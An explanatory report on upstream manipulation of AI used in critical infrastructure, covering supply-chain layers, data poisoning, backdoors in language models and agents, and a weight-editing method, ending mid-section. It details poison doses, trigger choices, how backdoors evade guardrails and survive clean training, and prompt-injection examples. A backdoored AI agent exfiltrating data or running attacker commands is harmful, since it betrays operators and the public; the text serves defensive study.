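# Upstream manipulation of AI components in critical infrastructure, and how to test for it

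## What is an upstream component, and where is AI used in critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as energy, water, transport, communications and health care, whose failure would seriously harm the public. Their operators now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast electricity demand, find failing equipment and identify patients at risk. Few operators make all of this AI themselves. Other people collect the data, train the model, write the software around it and host the result, and an operator may never deal with most of them.

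Upstream manipulation means deliberately altering one of those parts before it reaches the operator who depends on it. If a company sells the same model for predicting transformer failures to forty utilities, someone who tampers with it at the company reaches forty control rooms without breaking into any of them. If the model then fails at all forty on the same day, that is a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a faulty component.

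### The layers of the AI supply chain

The AI supply chain is everything that goes into building, delivering and running an AI system. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a security research survey from the Australian science agency CSIRO, divides it into eleven parts. The right-hand column below shows the usual arrangement for an operator that buys its AI. An operator that trains its own model handles several of these parts itself.

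| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Sensor logs, patient records, public or commercial datasets | The operator for its own records, outside publishers for the rest |
| Labelling pipelines | People and software that attach the right answer to each training example | The AI vendor or its contractors |
| Preprocessing code | Scripts that clean and reformat data | The vendor, often with open-source code |
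| Model weights | The numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour | The model's developer |
| Fine-tuning artefacts | Extra data and weight changes that fit a general model to one task | The vendor or a system integrator |
| Retrieval corpora | Documents the system looks up while it answers | The operator for its own manuals, equipment makers for theirs |
| Orchestration libraries | Software that connects a model to tools and databases | Open-source maintainers |
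| Inference services | The running model that answers requests | The vendor or a cloud company |
| Hardware | Processors and devices | Chip and equipment makers |
| Cloud providers | Rented computers and storage | The cloud company |
| Update channels | The route by which new versions arrive | The vendor |

"Upstream" is relative. A hospital's records vendor is upstream of the hospital but downstream of whoever trained the model the vendor licensed. An operator can also become a supplier. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, built a private generative AI platform and then began to offer it to other rural electric cooperatives, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory review of electricity transmission and distribution.

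Vendors also deliver models through updates, which can replace a model that was clean when purchased with an altered one. A model that runs on the vendor's servers never reaches the operator's premises.

Thapa and colleagues describe a "visibility gap": researchers tend to assume that a defender can inspect the data, the model and its dependencies, while infrastructure operators frequently rely on vendor-controlled components and have little access to their provenance (the record of where a component came from and who changed it). They say an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which lists the models, datasets, software and services in a system, would help, but they judge the tools for making one to be immature.

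### IT, OT and the Purdue levels

Information technology (IT) handles information, such as email, billing and payroll. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controller that opens a valve in a water plant. A fault in either can lose data or stop work, but an OT fault can also move heavy, hot or toxic material.

Engineers commonly represent an industrial site using the Purdue model, a stack of levels with the machinery at the bottom and the business network at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and allied agencies, maps examples of AI to these levels.

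| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Mainly a source of training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that regulate a process | Lightweight pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory software and operator screens for one process | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
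| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site, including databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise networks | Business IT | Language models and software agents for workflows, threat detection across IT and OT data |

Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a classification, typically sit at levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text, typically sit at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data that the operator has exported from the OT network. Because the examples include potential uses as well as established ones, they are useful for deciding where to look for AI but not for estimating how widely it is used.

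The word "pre-trained" in that table matters for upstream manipulation because it means somebody else trained the model at level 1, and the operator may have received it inside the controller. CISA also notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. Such a device connects the bottom levels directly to an outside company, so the separation of levels describes the site less accurately than it used to.

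### What counts as upstream manipulation

Upstream manipulation occurs when an adversary changes a component before it reaches the operator. For example, someone at a software supplier could alter a transformer-monitoring model so that it ignores one pattern of overheating, and every utility that installed the model would then have the same flaw in its monitoring. Infrastructure models also give wrong outputs for many other reasons, most of them innocent.

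In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model that has not been tampered with. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces the standard example, a photograph of a school bus that a classifier labels an ostrich after the attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. In critical infrastructure, an attacker could alter a drone photograph so that an uncompromised inspection model passes a cracked insulator.

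Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, doubt that such attacks are the main practical danger, because most of them depend on calculations about the model's internals that a real attacker may be unable to make. Someone who already has access to the surrounding computer system will often find it easier to tamper directly with the AI's model, data, software, run-time environment or hardware. Their argument assumes the attacker has that access, and a supply chain is one way to get it.

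Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. For example, a contractor's maintenance ticket might include a line telling the utility's assistant to mark a pump alarm as resolved. Prompt injection can also be upstream manipulation when the text comes from a supplier. Thapa and colleagues give the example of a transmission operator whose vendor-provided assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories. An adversary who plants instructions in one of those advisories at its source is both injecting a prompt and manipulating a supply-chain component.

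Some errors are accidental and involve no adversary. CISA's main example is model drift, where a model loses accuracy because conditions have changed since it was trained. A demand forecast based on weather and time of day will become inaccurate after a large data centre connects to the local grid, because the data centre's consumption depends on its computing load. Control room operators may not be able to tell drift from sabotage.

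### Poisoning, backdoors and the BadNets stop sign

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Sometimes the attacker only wants the model to perform worse. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen input or condition, called the trigger, is present. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but an attacker with access to the model's weights can also create one by editing them. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended.

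The experiment that made these terms familiar dates from 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside party to train a neural network, or downloads one ready-made. The customer tests the delivered network on private validation data and accepts it if accuracy reaches some threshold $a^*$. A malicious trainer therefore has two goals. Write $F_{adv}$ for the backdoored network and $F^*$ for the one an honest trainer would have delivered:

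- on the customer's validation data, the accuracy of $F_{adv}$ is at least $a^*$;
- for every input $x$ that contains the trigger, $F_{adv}(x) = l(x)$, where $l(x)$ is a label of the attacker's choosing that differs from $F^*(x)$.

The researchers tested this on a traffic-sign detector, using 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the training images, added a small picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained the detector on the original and altered images without changing its architecture, so the backdoor existed only in the weights.

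With a yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs (the attack success rate). With a picture of a flower as the trigger, clean accuracy was 90.2% and the attack success rate was 93.7%. The backdoored network also labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

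Some of the damage does not show up in the averages. Under the yellow-square attack, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. Comparing each class with an honestly trained model might have made a customer suspicious, but customers who outsource training usually have no such model.

This was a small network by current standards, and Gu and colleagues gave their attacker complete control over training. The roadside test used one photograph and did not involve a car driving past the sign. The experiment showed that ordinary training can fit a second, hidden rule into a network alongside the intended one with little loss of accuracy. Gu and colleagues also pointed out why a fix for evasion would not fix backdoors. Evasion exploits a bug in a model that has not been tampered with, while a backdoored model recognises a feature of the input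 and responds to it, as neural networks are designed to do.

### How much infrastructure AI comes from outside

Thapa and colleagues call the public evidence uneven across sectors, and the best counts come from hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of nonfederal acute-care hospitals in the US used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it, 80% had models from their health-record vendor, 52% from another outside company and 50% from their own staff. Many used more than one source. About half of the invited hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the results to compensate.

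Roughly seven in ten of the AI-using hospitals in the sample depend on the same company for their records. Customers of that company's market-leading record system made up 1,197 of the 2,080 hospitals behind these figures, and nine in ten of them used predictive AI, compared with half of the other hospitals. The survey doesn't show how many hospitals share a model, but the conditions for a common-mode failure exist. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, but a BadNet passes that kind of check.

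*Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that in the same 2024 survey, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI inside the health record and another 24.7% planned to within a year. *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (Fierce Healthcare) covers a 2026 poll of executives at 120 US health systems, 75% of which had at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. The two surveys don't form a trend, because one counts hospitals and the other counts health systems.

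Most figures on AI use in the electricity sector come from consultancies, which sell advice on AI. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of surveyed utilities use AI to forecast demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. T&D World's *Deloitte*, a trade-press report on a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, reports that every utility surveyed was at least piloting traditional AI and 68% were piloting or deploying generative AI. Those figures include pilots, and Deloitte puts actual deployment in infrastructure maintenance at 35% to 52%, depending on the use.

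None of those percentages distinguishes AI that was bought from AI built in-house. According to Stewart and colleagues, utilities build AI themselves, buy products that already contain it, or install devices with AI inside. Large utilities can afford to build and to test several tools. Small ones tend to buy, and often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier to make changes. Some products serve many functions or devices. Stewart and colleagues list GE Vernova's GridOS family among commercial tools for predictive maintenance, fault location, and the management of small generators and batteries. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding NVIDIA processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices.

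When an AI system fails, companies do not always blame the party that controls it. According to S&P Global, 36% of energy and utility companies mostly hold their internal technical team responsible for an autonomous AI system's failure, and 26% mostly hold the AI vendor responsible.

### Advice and direct control

Most of the AI in these examples advises people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools in use at ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas. One forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads, and the other flags abnormal market prices. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that sifts outage reports for its staff, and Southern California Edison has a chatbot that searches telecom manuals for the engineers who run its communications network. Security teams are similarly cautious. In a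 survey from Nozomi Networks, which sells OT security products, 33.8% of respondents used AI to detect threats to OT, but only 5.0% had agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, in production for OT security.

Direct control by AI is rarer. The small models inside level 1 controllers are one form. Stewart and colleagues also cite Entergy Louisiana, whose system predicts transformer failures from smart-meter data and automatically reroutes power and isolates faults. They repeat a report that the system prevented 536 outages. It is hard to tell from their account how much of the switching the model decides and how much is conventional automation, so the figure is weak evidence about direct control by AI.

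An adviser's mistake takes effect only if a person acts on it, which gives some protection, though how much depends on the person's circumstances. In the transmission scenario of Thapa and colleagues, the compromised assistant recommends an unsafe switching action to an operator who is short of time, tired of alarms and lacks information. The operator may accept the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure.

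## How can poisoned data plant a behaviour in a model?

The BadNets attacker ran the whole training process. Few people who want to sabotage an infrastructure model could do that, but many could leave material where its developer will later collect it. That is enough access for data poisoning, because the developer then trains the model on the attacker's examples along with the rest of the dataset.

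### Why a few examples can be enough

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the answers in the training data. Suppose a vendor trains a model to mark maintenance alerts as urgent or routine, using 100,000 past alerts. Someone has slipped in another 300 that describe serious faults, contain an unusual equipment code and carry the label "routine". The model reduces its loss on the clean alerts by learning to recognise serious faults. On the 300 poisoned alerts, that would lead it to answer "urgent", which doesn't match the label, so it reduces its loss there by also learning that the code means "routine".

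The two rules barely interfere with each other. Clean alerts don't contain the code, so training on them never penalises the model for learning the rule about the code. That rule doesn't change the output for alerts without the code, so the vendor's accuracy results will look normal unless the tests happen to include the code.

In mathematical terms, the BadNets attacker's two goals become a loss with two parts, and the attacker wants weights $\theta$ that make it small:

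$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus t),\,y^{\dagger})\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, $y$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The expression $x\oplus t$ is the input with the trigger $t$ added, and $y^{\dagger}$ is the response the attacker wants. The left-hand part covers clean inputs and the right-hand part covers triggered ones. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal behaviour.

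An attacker who controls training can minimise this loss directly. One who can only add data gets nearly the same effect through the dataset. If the developer trains on $n_c$ clean and $n_p$ poisoned examples, the average training loss has the same two parts, up to a constant factor, with $\lambda = n_p/n_c$. In the maintenance example, this ratio is only 0.003, but a backdoor can still form because the clean part of the loss barely penalises it.

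Malware scanners are little help in finding a backdoor that a model learned in training. They look for malicious code, which an attacker can hide in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model. A learned backdoor need not contain any such code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

### Web data

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of that text comes from public websites, where anyone can publish.

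*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed how an outsider could get chosen content into datasets of this kind. Publishers of large image collections often gave out lists of web addresses instead of the images. Some addresses pointed to domains whose registration had lapsed, so an attacker could buy a domain and serve different images to everyone who downloaded the collection afterwards. The paper estimated that control of 0.01% of either of two well-known collections would have cost $60. It also pointed out that Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a schedule, so an attacker who edits a page shortly before a snapshot can get the edit into training data even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

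Those findings concerned access to the data and did not establish what the content would do to a model. Attackers still seem able to get content into the data by publishing it on the web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Graf and colleagues found in 2026 that planted content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

Earlier experiments on how much planted text an attacker needs assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned text for a larger model, and the largest models would be the hardest to attack. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant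 Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about twenty tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through each corpus. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

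With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 marks noticeable degradation, and the successful attacks produced increases above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack had the same outcome even when the poisoned share was about twenty times smaller.

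The planted behaviour was very narrow. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it in a model straight after pretraining, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. A control-room assistant that produced nonsense whenever a certain phrase came up would be a nuisance, and its users would notice. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a finished assistant do something subtle, such as play down one kind of fault.

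Souly and colleagues also tried a second behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. The number of poisoned samples again determined success, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. When they then continued training on clean text alone, the attack success rate slowly declined. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three mixtures to compare, they drew no general rule.

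### Pretraining poison in a finished agent

Hu and colleagues addressed the two main gaps in that work by planting an action instead of garbled text and putting the model through complete later training. Their models were agents that work at a command line, where each output runs as a command on the user's machine. The planted command downloads a script from an attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, and so keeps control over what the memorised command does.

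In one experiment, models of three sizes were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They were then trained on clean data, first on example conversations and tool use, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable results. Immediately after pretraining, the attack rarely worked because the models had not yet learned the format of requests to an agent. The backdoor appeared once the example conversations had taught them that format, and the two later stages changed it little.

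The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, in this case Anthropic. An employee of that company would supply the trigger just by asking for help with a file. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. The rates after all training were:

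| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string in text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than it would on a single request. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a command that takes over a machine, but would be less reasonable for a backdoor that had to work on one particular day.

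Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. The company-name trigger worked as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poison as on those that had, so the models had learned the general pattern.

The results depended heavily on how the poison was worded. Some documents imitated transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger. Others stated in ordinary prose, for example in a changelog or a runbook, that the trigger calls for the command. In the largest model, prose statements produced the 92.7% in the table, while imitation transcripts produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a transcript teaches a habit of response, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, whereas a statement teaches a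 supposed fact, which that training would not correct. They did not test this explanation directly. The prose statements are also harder to filter out of web text, because a false sentence in a technical document is much harder to spot than a fake conversation.

The results at lower doses are weaker. With the rare string and a single training run per dose, the attack succeeded after all training on 20.0% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The slight rise at the lowest dose is probably noise. That dose was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, compared with about 420,000 tokens in the 250 longer documents of the gibberish experiment. A similar amount of poison thus produced gibberish reliably in a raw model but a harmful command only rarely in a finished agent.

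Success rose with model size in every configuration, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not test this. Commercial developers commonly add a stage of training on higher-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on the poison is unknown. The planted action was a fixed string, and it remains unknown whether pretraining poison can plant behaviour that adapts to its circumstances, such as adding subtle flaws tailored to each program a coding agent edits.

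### Fine-tuning sets

Infrastructure vendors are more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to pretrain one. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than the web corpora used for pretraining, and they often come from contractors, customers or public repositories.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also matters most in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Varying the amount of harmless training data had little effect on attack success, and the models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. However, the team notes that researchers have studied how feasible it is to get poisoned data into a fine-tuning set less than how feasible it is to get it onto the web.

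*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied the fine-tuning of agents. An agent's training data consists of traces, which record what it observed and did at each step. The attacker has the same two-part objective, except that the response is an action. In most of the experiments, the malicious action was to send a user's information to the attacker's server. The researchers used two standard test environments, $\tau$-Bench and WebArena. In $\tau$-Bench, an agent serves retail or airline customers by calling software tools. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites.

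One study began with an attacker who supplies some of the traces used to fine-tune an agent. In the retail setting, the study fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 clean traces mixed with poisoned ones. Forty poisoned traces had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. In the web setting, with 45,000 clean samples, the backdoor first appeared at 225 poisoned samples, and 454 raised the success rate to 99%. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones.

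Larger models were no more resistant to the attack. With 200 poisoned retail traces, it succeeded 47% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks didn't help either. They raised the share of tasks completed from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training rewarded the agent only for finishing the task, which an agent can do while also leaking the data.

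The malicious action was easier to notice when it interfered with the task. Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to go to the attacker's website when triggered. The attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks. This suggests that in infrastructure, a planted behaviour would stay hidden longer if it let the system keep doing its work.

The team ran four commercial and open guardrail models over the poisoned traces before training. None flagged more than 8% of them. The model that flagged the most poisoned traces in the retail setting also flagged 52% of the clean ones, apparently because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers.

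### A poisoned model with clean fine-tuning

In the second attack that Boisvert and colleagues tested, the developer's own data is clean but the downloaded model already has a backdoor. The researchers poisoned models at rates of 50% in the retail setting and 25% in the web setting, then continued training them on clean examples. For the tool-using agent they used up to 5,000 examples, only 70 of them from the airline tasks in the final test. For the web agent they used the original training data with the poison removed, which should be close to ideal for a defender. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the tool-using agent and every time with the web agent.

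These results come from high poison rates, which are realistic for a malicious publisher because a developer who downloads a model has no control over how heavily it was poisoned. They don't show how long a backdoor would last in a model that had absorbed a hundred poisoned traces by accident. The team also tested a published method that looks for suspicious changes in the weights. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of benign tool-use tasks and all benign web tasks.

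*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, examines these routes for coding agents, which write and run software. It describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, meaning that the attacker's code runs on the machine where the agent works. A coding agent at a company that makes grid software may be able to edit the programs that the company ships to utilities, so a poisoned dataset could affect a utility that uses no AI.

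Training on clean data removes some backdoors, depending on the trigger. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to copy the outputs of a "teacher" model. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports experiments on image classifiers whose teachers responded to artificial triggers almost every time. Students trained on those teachers' outputs for clean images had an attack success rate close to zero, because artificial triggers never appear in clean images and the students were never trained on the teachers' responses to them. A backdoor with a more natural trigger did carry over. The attacker created it by relabelling training images that satisfied a certain rule, without altering the images themselves. Ordinary images can also satisfy the rule, so the teacher's outputs on clean data included the planted behaviour.

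### Records of agents at work

Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly run a capable "teacher" agent on websites or tools, record what it does and fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. A vendor might, for example, record an agent that reads equipment manuals and closes maintenance tickets. An attacker who controls something the teacher reads can then poison the dataset without editing it directly.

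Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. In their retail experiment, a tool described as keeping compliance logs returned an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. The teacher followed it in 200 traces, 5% of the total. In the web experiment, the researchers hid similar instructions in pages that the teacher visited. Two AI filters then checked each recording for coherence and quality, and 1,242 poisoned samples passed, making up 2.3% of the final set.

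After the poisoned fine-tuning, the student models leaked data in 100% of retail tests and about 92% of web tests when they were given the same text. Ordinary prompt injection alone does not explain these rates. Before the fine-tuning, the injected text worked on the students 17% of the time in the retail setting and 41% in the web setting, so the training made the leak much more reliable.

This backdoor is more limited than the others because its trigger is the injected instruction itself. The finished agent has to encounter that instruction again, and its text is visible in the training data. One guardrail model found 69% of the poisoned web samples without flagging any clean ones. Removing those would still leave more than 370 poisoned samples, above the 225 at which the directly poisoned web agent began to misbehave. None of the guardrails found more than 21% of the poisoned retail traces.

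### When the count matters more than the share

Adding clean data dilutes poison only if the clean data teaches the model something that conflicts with it, which doesn't happen when the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. The number of poisoned examples therefore matters more than their share of the training data when the trigger is rare in clean data, the poison is spread through training, and the planted response is simple. The experiments of Souly and colleagues met all of these conditions, and they varied the amount of clean data independently of the amount of poison, which is necessary to separate the effect of number from the effect of share.

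They also found an exception, which was that the model needed more poisoned samples in total when they packed many into the same training step. They hypothesize that a backdoor depends on a certain number of successive weight updates, and that ten samples in one update do less than ten samples in ten updates. An outsider's documents would normally be far apart in a web corpus, so this exception probably doesn't help defenders much.

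The other experiments cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters more. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens throughout, so the number and share always changed together. The same is true within each setting that Boisvert and colleagues tested.

The 250 figure is not a universal threshold, because the number needed depends on the trigger, the response and the training that follows. The retail agent needed about 100 traces. When Boisvert and colleagues replaced their natural-looking web trigger with random-looking text of the same length, more than 2,000 poisoned samples gave only 8% success, compared with 98% for the natural-looking trigger. In the command-line experiment, the 0.1% dose was roughly half a million documents, estimated from the size of the smallest dose, and gave 10.5% success with the rare string. The fixed-number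 result does rule out the idea that a large enough corpus dilutes the poison until it has no effect.

The share of poisoned data still affects how likely a reviewer is to come across it. A reviewer who reads 100 random traces from a set that is 2.5% poison has about a 92% chance of reading at least one poisoned trace, but may not recognise it. If the documents in a 260-billion-token corpus average 1,000 tokens, a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones. The same 250 documents would be even harder to find in a larger corpus.

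### What access the attacks assume

The attackers in the table below differ in what they must control before the final training run and in how the trigger reaches the finished model. None of them needs to see the developer's final weights or take part in that run.

| Attack | Before or during training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues | Place a few hundred documents in the pretraining corpus | Get the trigger phrase into the model's input |
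| Command-line backdoor, Hu and colleagues | Place documents in the corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens, without knowing the model or later training | Plant the rare string where the agent will read it, or wait for a user to mention a matching file path |
| Poisoned traces, Boisvert and colleagues | Supply some of the fine-tuning data and know which actions the agent can take | Put the trigger in a web page or tool result |
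| Poisoned base model, Boisvert and colleagues | Publish a model that the developer chooses to download | Put the trigger in a web page or tool result |
| Poisoned environment, Boisvert and colleagues | Control a page or tool that the data-collecting agent uses | Show the finished agent the same text again |

Most of these backdoors may stay dormant in an agent confined to a plant's internal network, because the agent may never read a page that an outsider controls. The file-path trigger is more worrying in that setting, because the operator's own staff would activate it. Hu and colleagues report that 2026 work by Bouaziz and colleagues also found that a trigger need not appear explicitly in the poisoned corpus, so a developer could not count on finding it by searching the text.

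Isolation also limits what a triggered agent can do. A command that downloads a script fails on a machine with no internet connection, and the agent can't send out stolen data unless it has another route. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose actions that stay inside the network, such as deleting data or changing permissions. An isolated model can also still give bad advice. Planting pages on the web would achieve nothing against a model that forecasts load from a utility's own meter readings, and the attacker would have to reach the readings or the people who process them.

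## How can a finished model be altered, and does the change survive further training?

Data poisoning creates a backdoor through the developer's own training run. Someone who can overwrite a model's weights can add one directly after training, perhaps even after the model has passed its tests. An employee of the developer may already have that access. An outsider could get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, as Pogorelec reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker can change a copy without breaking into any system and publish it as a convenient compressed or specialised version.

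Weight editing began as a research tool. Rank-one model editing (ROME), introduced in 2022, changes a fact stored in a model by making a small adjustment to its weights. In 2023, Mithril Security used it to make an open model repeat a chosen falsehood, then uploaded the result to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. Hijacking an agent takes more precision than planting a falsehood, because the software around the model runs a command only if the model writes it in exactly the right format.

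### Reusing dormant neurons

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Lazarus, a method that achieves this precision by changing fewer than ten neurons. Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered the core idea in February 2026.

A language model represents its current context as a long list of numbers. A series of layers revises the list, and the model then converts it into a probability for every possible next token. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer. Its input weights determine which contexts it responds to, and its output weights determine what it adds to the list in response. If $h$ is the list, neuron $n$ adds $a_n(h)\,w_n$, where $a_n(h)$ is the strength of its response and $w_n$ is its fixed list of output weights.

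The last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model can contain more than 12,000 neurons, and many of them contribute very little. Zeng and colleagues call a set of neurons dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on normal text. They measure the change using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A set $\mathcal{N}$ is dormant to within a tolerance $\kappa$ if

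$$\operatorname{mean}_{x}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\mu^{-\mathcal{N}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le\kappa,$$

where $x$ ranges over normal contexts, $\mu$ gives the original model's next-token probabilities and $\mu^{-\mathcal{N}}$ gives the probabilities with those neurons switched off. In two of the three models they tested, the researchers could switch off 128 neurons at once and keep this average below 0.001. By a standard inequality, the probability that moves from some tokens to others then averages at most $\sqrt{0.001/2}$, or about 2.2%.

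Reusing a dormant neuron therefore barely affects the model's performance, provided the neuron remains inactive on normal text after the change. Lazarus adjusts the neuron's input weights so that it responds to the trigger, and its output weights so that its response strongly favours one token. Each neuron supplies one token of the command. The first responds to the trigger, the second to the trigger followed by the first token, and so on until the command is complete. The last layer suits this purpose because the model has extracted a lot of information about the context by then, and anything added there directly affects the next token.

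The edit works only if the inputs to the last layer are distinguishable between contexts with and without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on these inputs, and the classifiers could often tell the two kinds of context apart on new tasks. Some of the information came from the surrounding text, since a classifier did better than chance even when the text stopped just before the trigger. The team also proved that editing $P$ neurons is enough to produce a command of $P$ tokens if the contexts are separable in this way and some other conditions hold.

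### Why a short command is enough

A handful of tokens is enough for a command that downloads a script and runs it, though not for a plan to damage a pumping station. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of command in their pretraining attack. After the command runs, the rest of the attack happens in ordinary software, with the agent's permissions. For an agent with a command line, network access and stored credentials, Zeng and colleagues compare the result to giving the attacker a remote login as the user.

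The possible damage therefore depends much more on the agent's permissions than on the size of the edit. An agent that can change configuration files on a utility's servers could do serious harm, while an assistant that can only display text to an engineer cannot run the command.

The trigger can be in the user's request or in something the agent reads while it works, such as a date or a server name. Even an operator who tested the agent first could miss a trigger like the name of the production server. The agent would behave normally on a test network where that name never appeared, and could then misbehave on its first day of real use.

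### Results by model

The team tested Lazarus on three open-weight models: NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. They used a harmless command that prints a marker. The table gives the results for two of the models when the trigger was a common word or string in the agent's working text.

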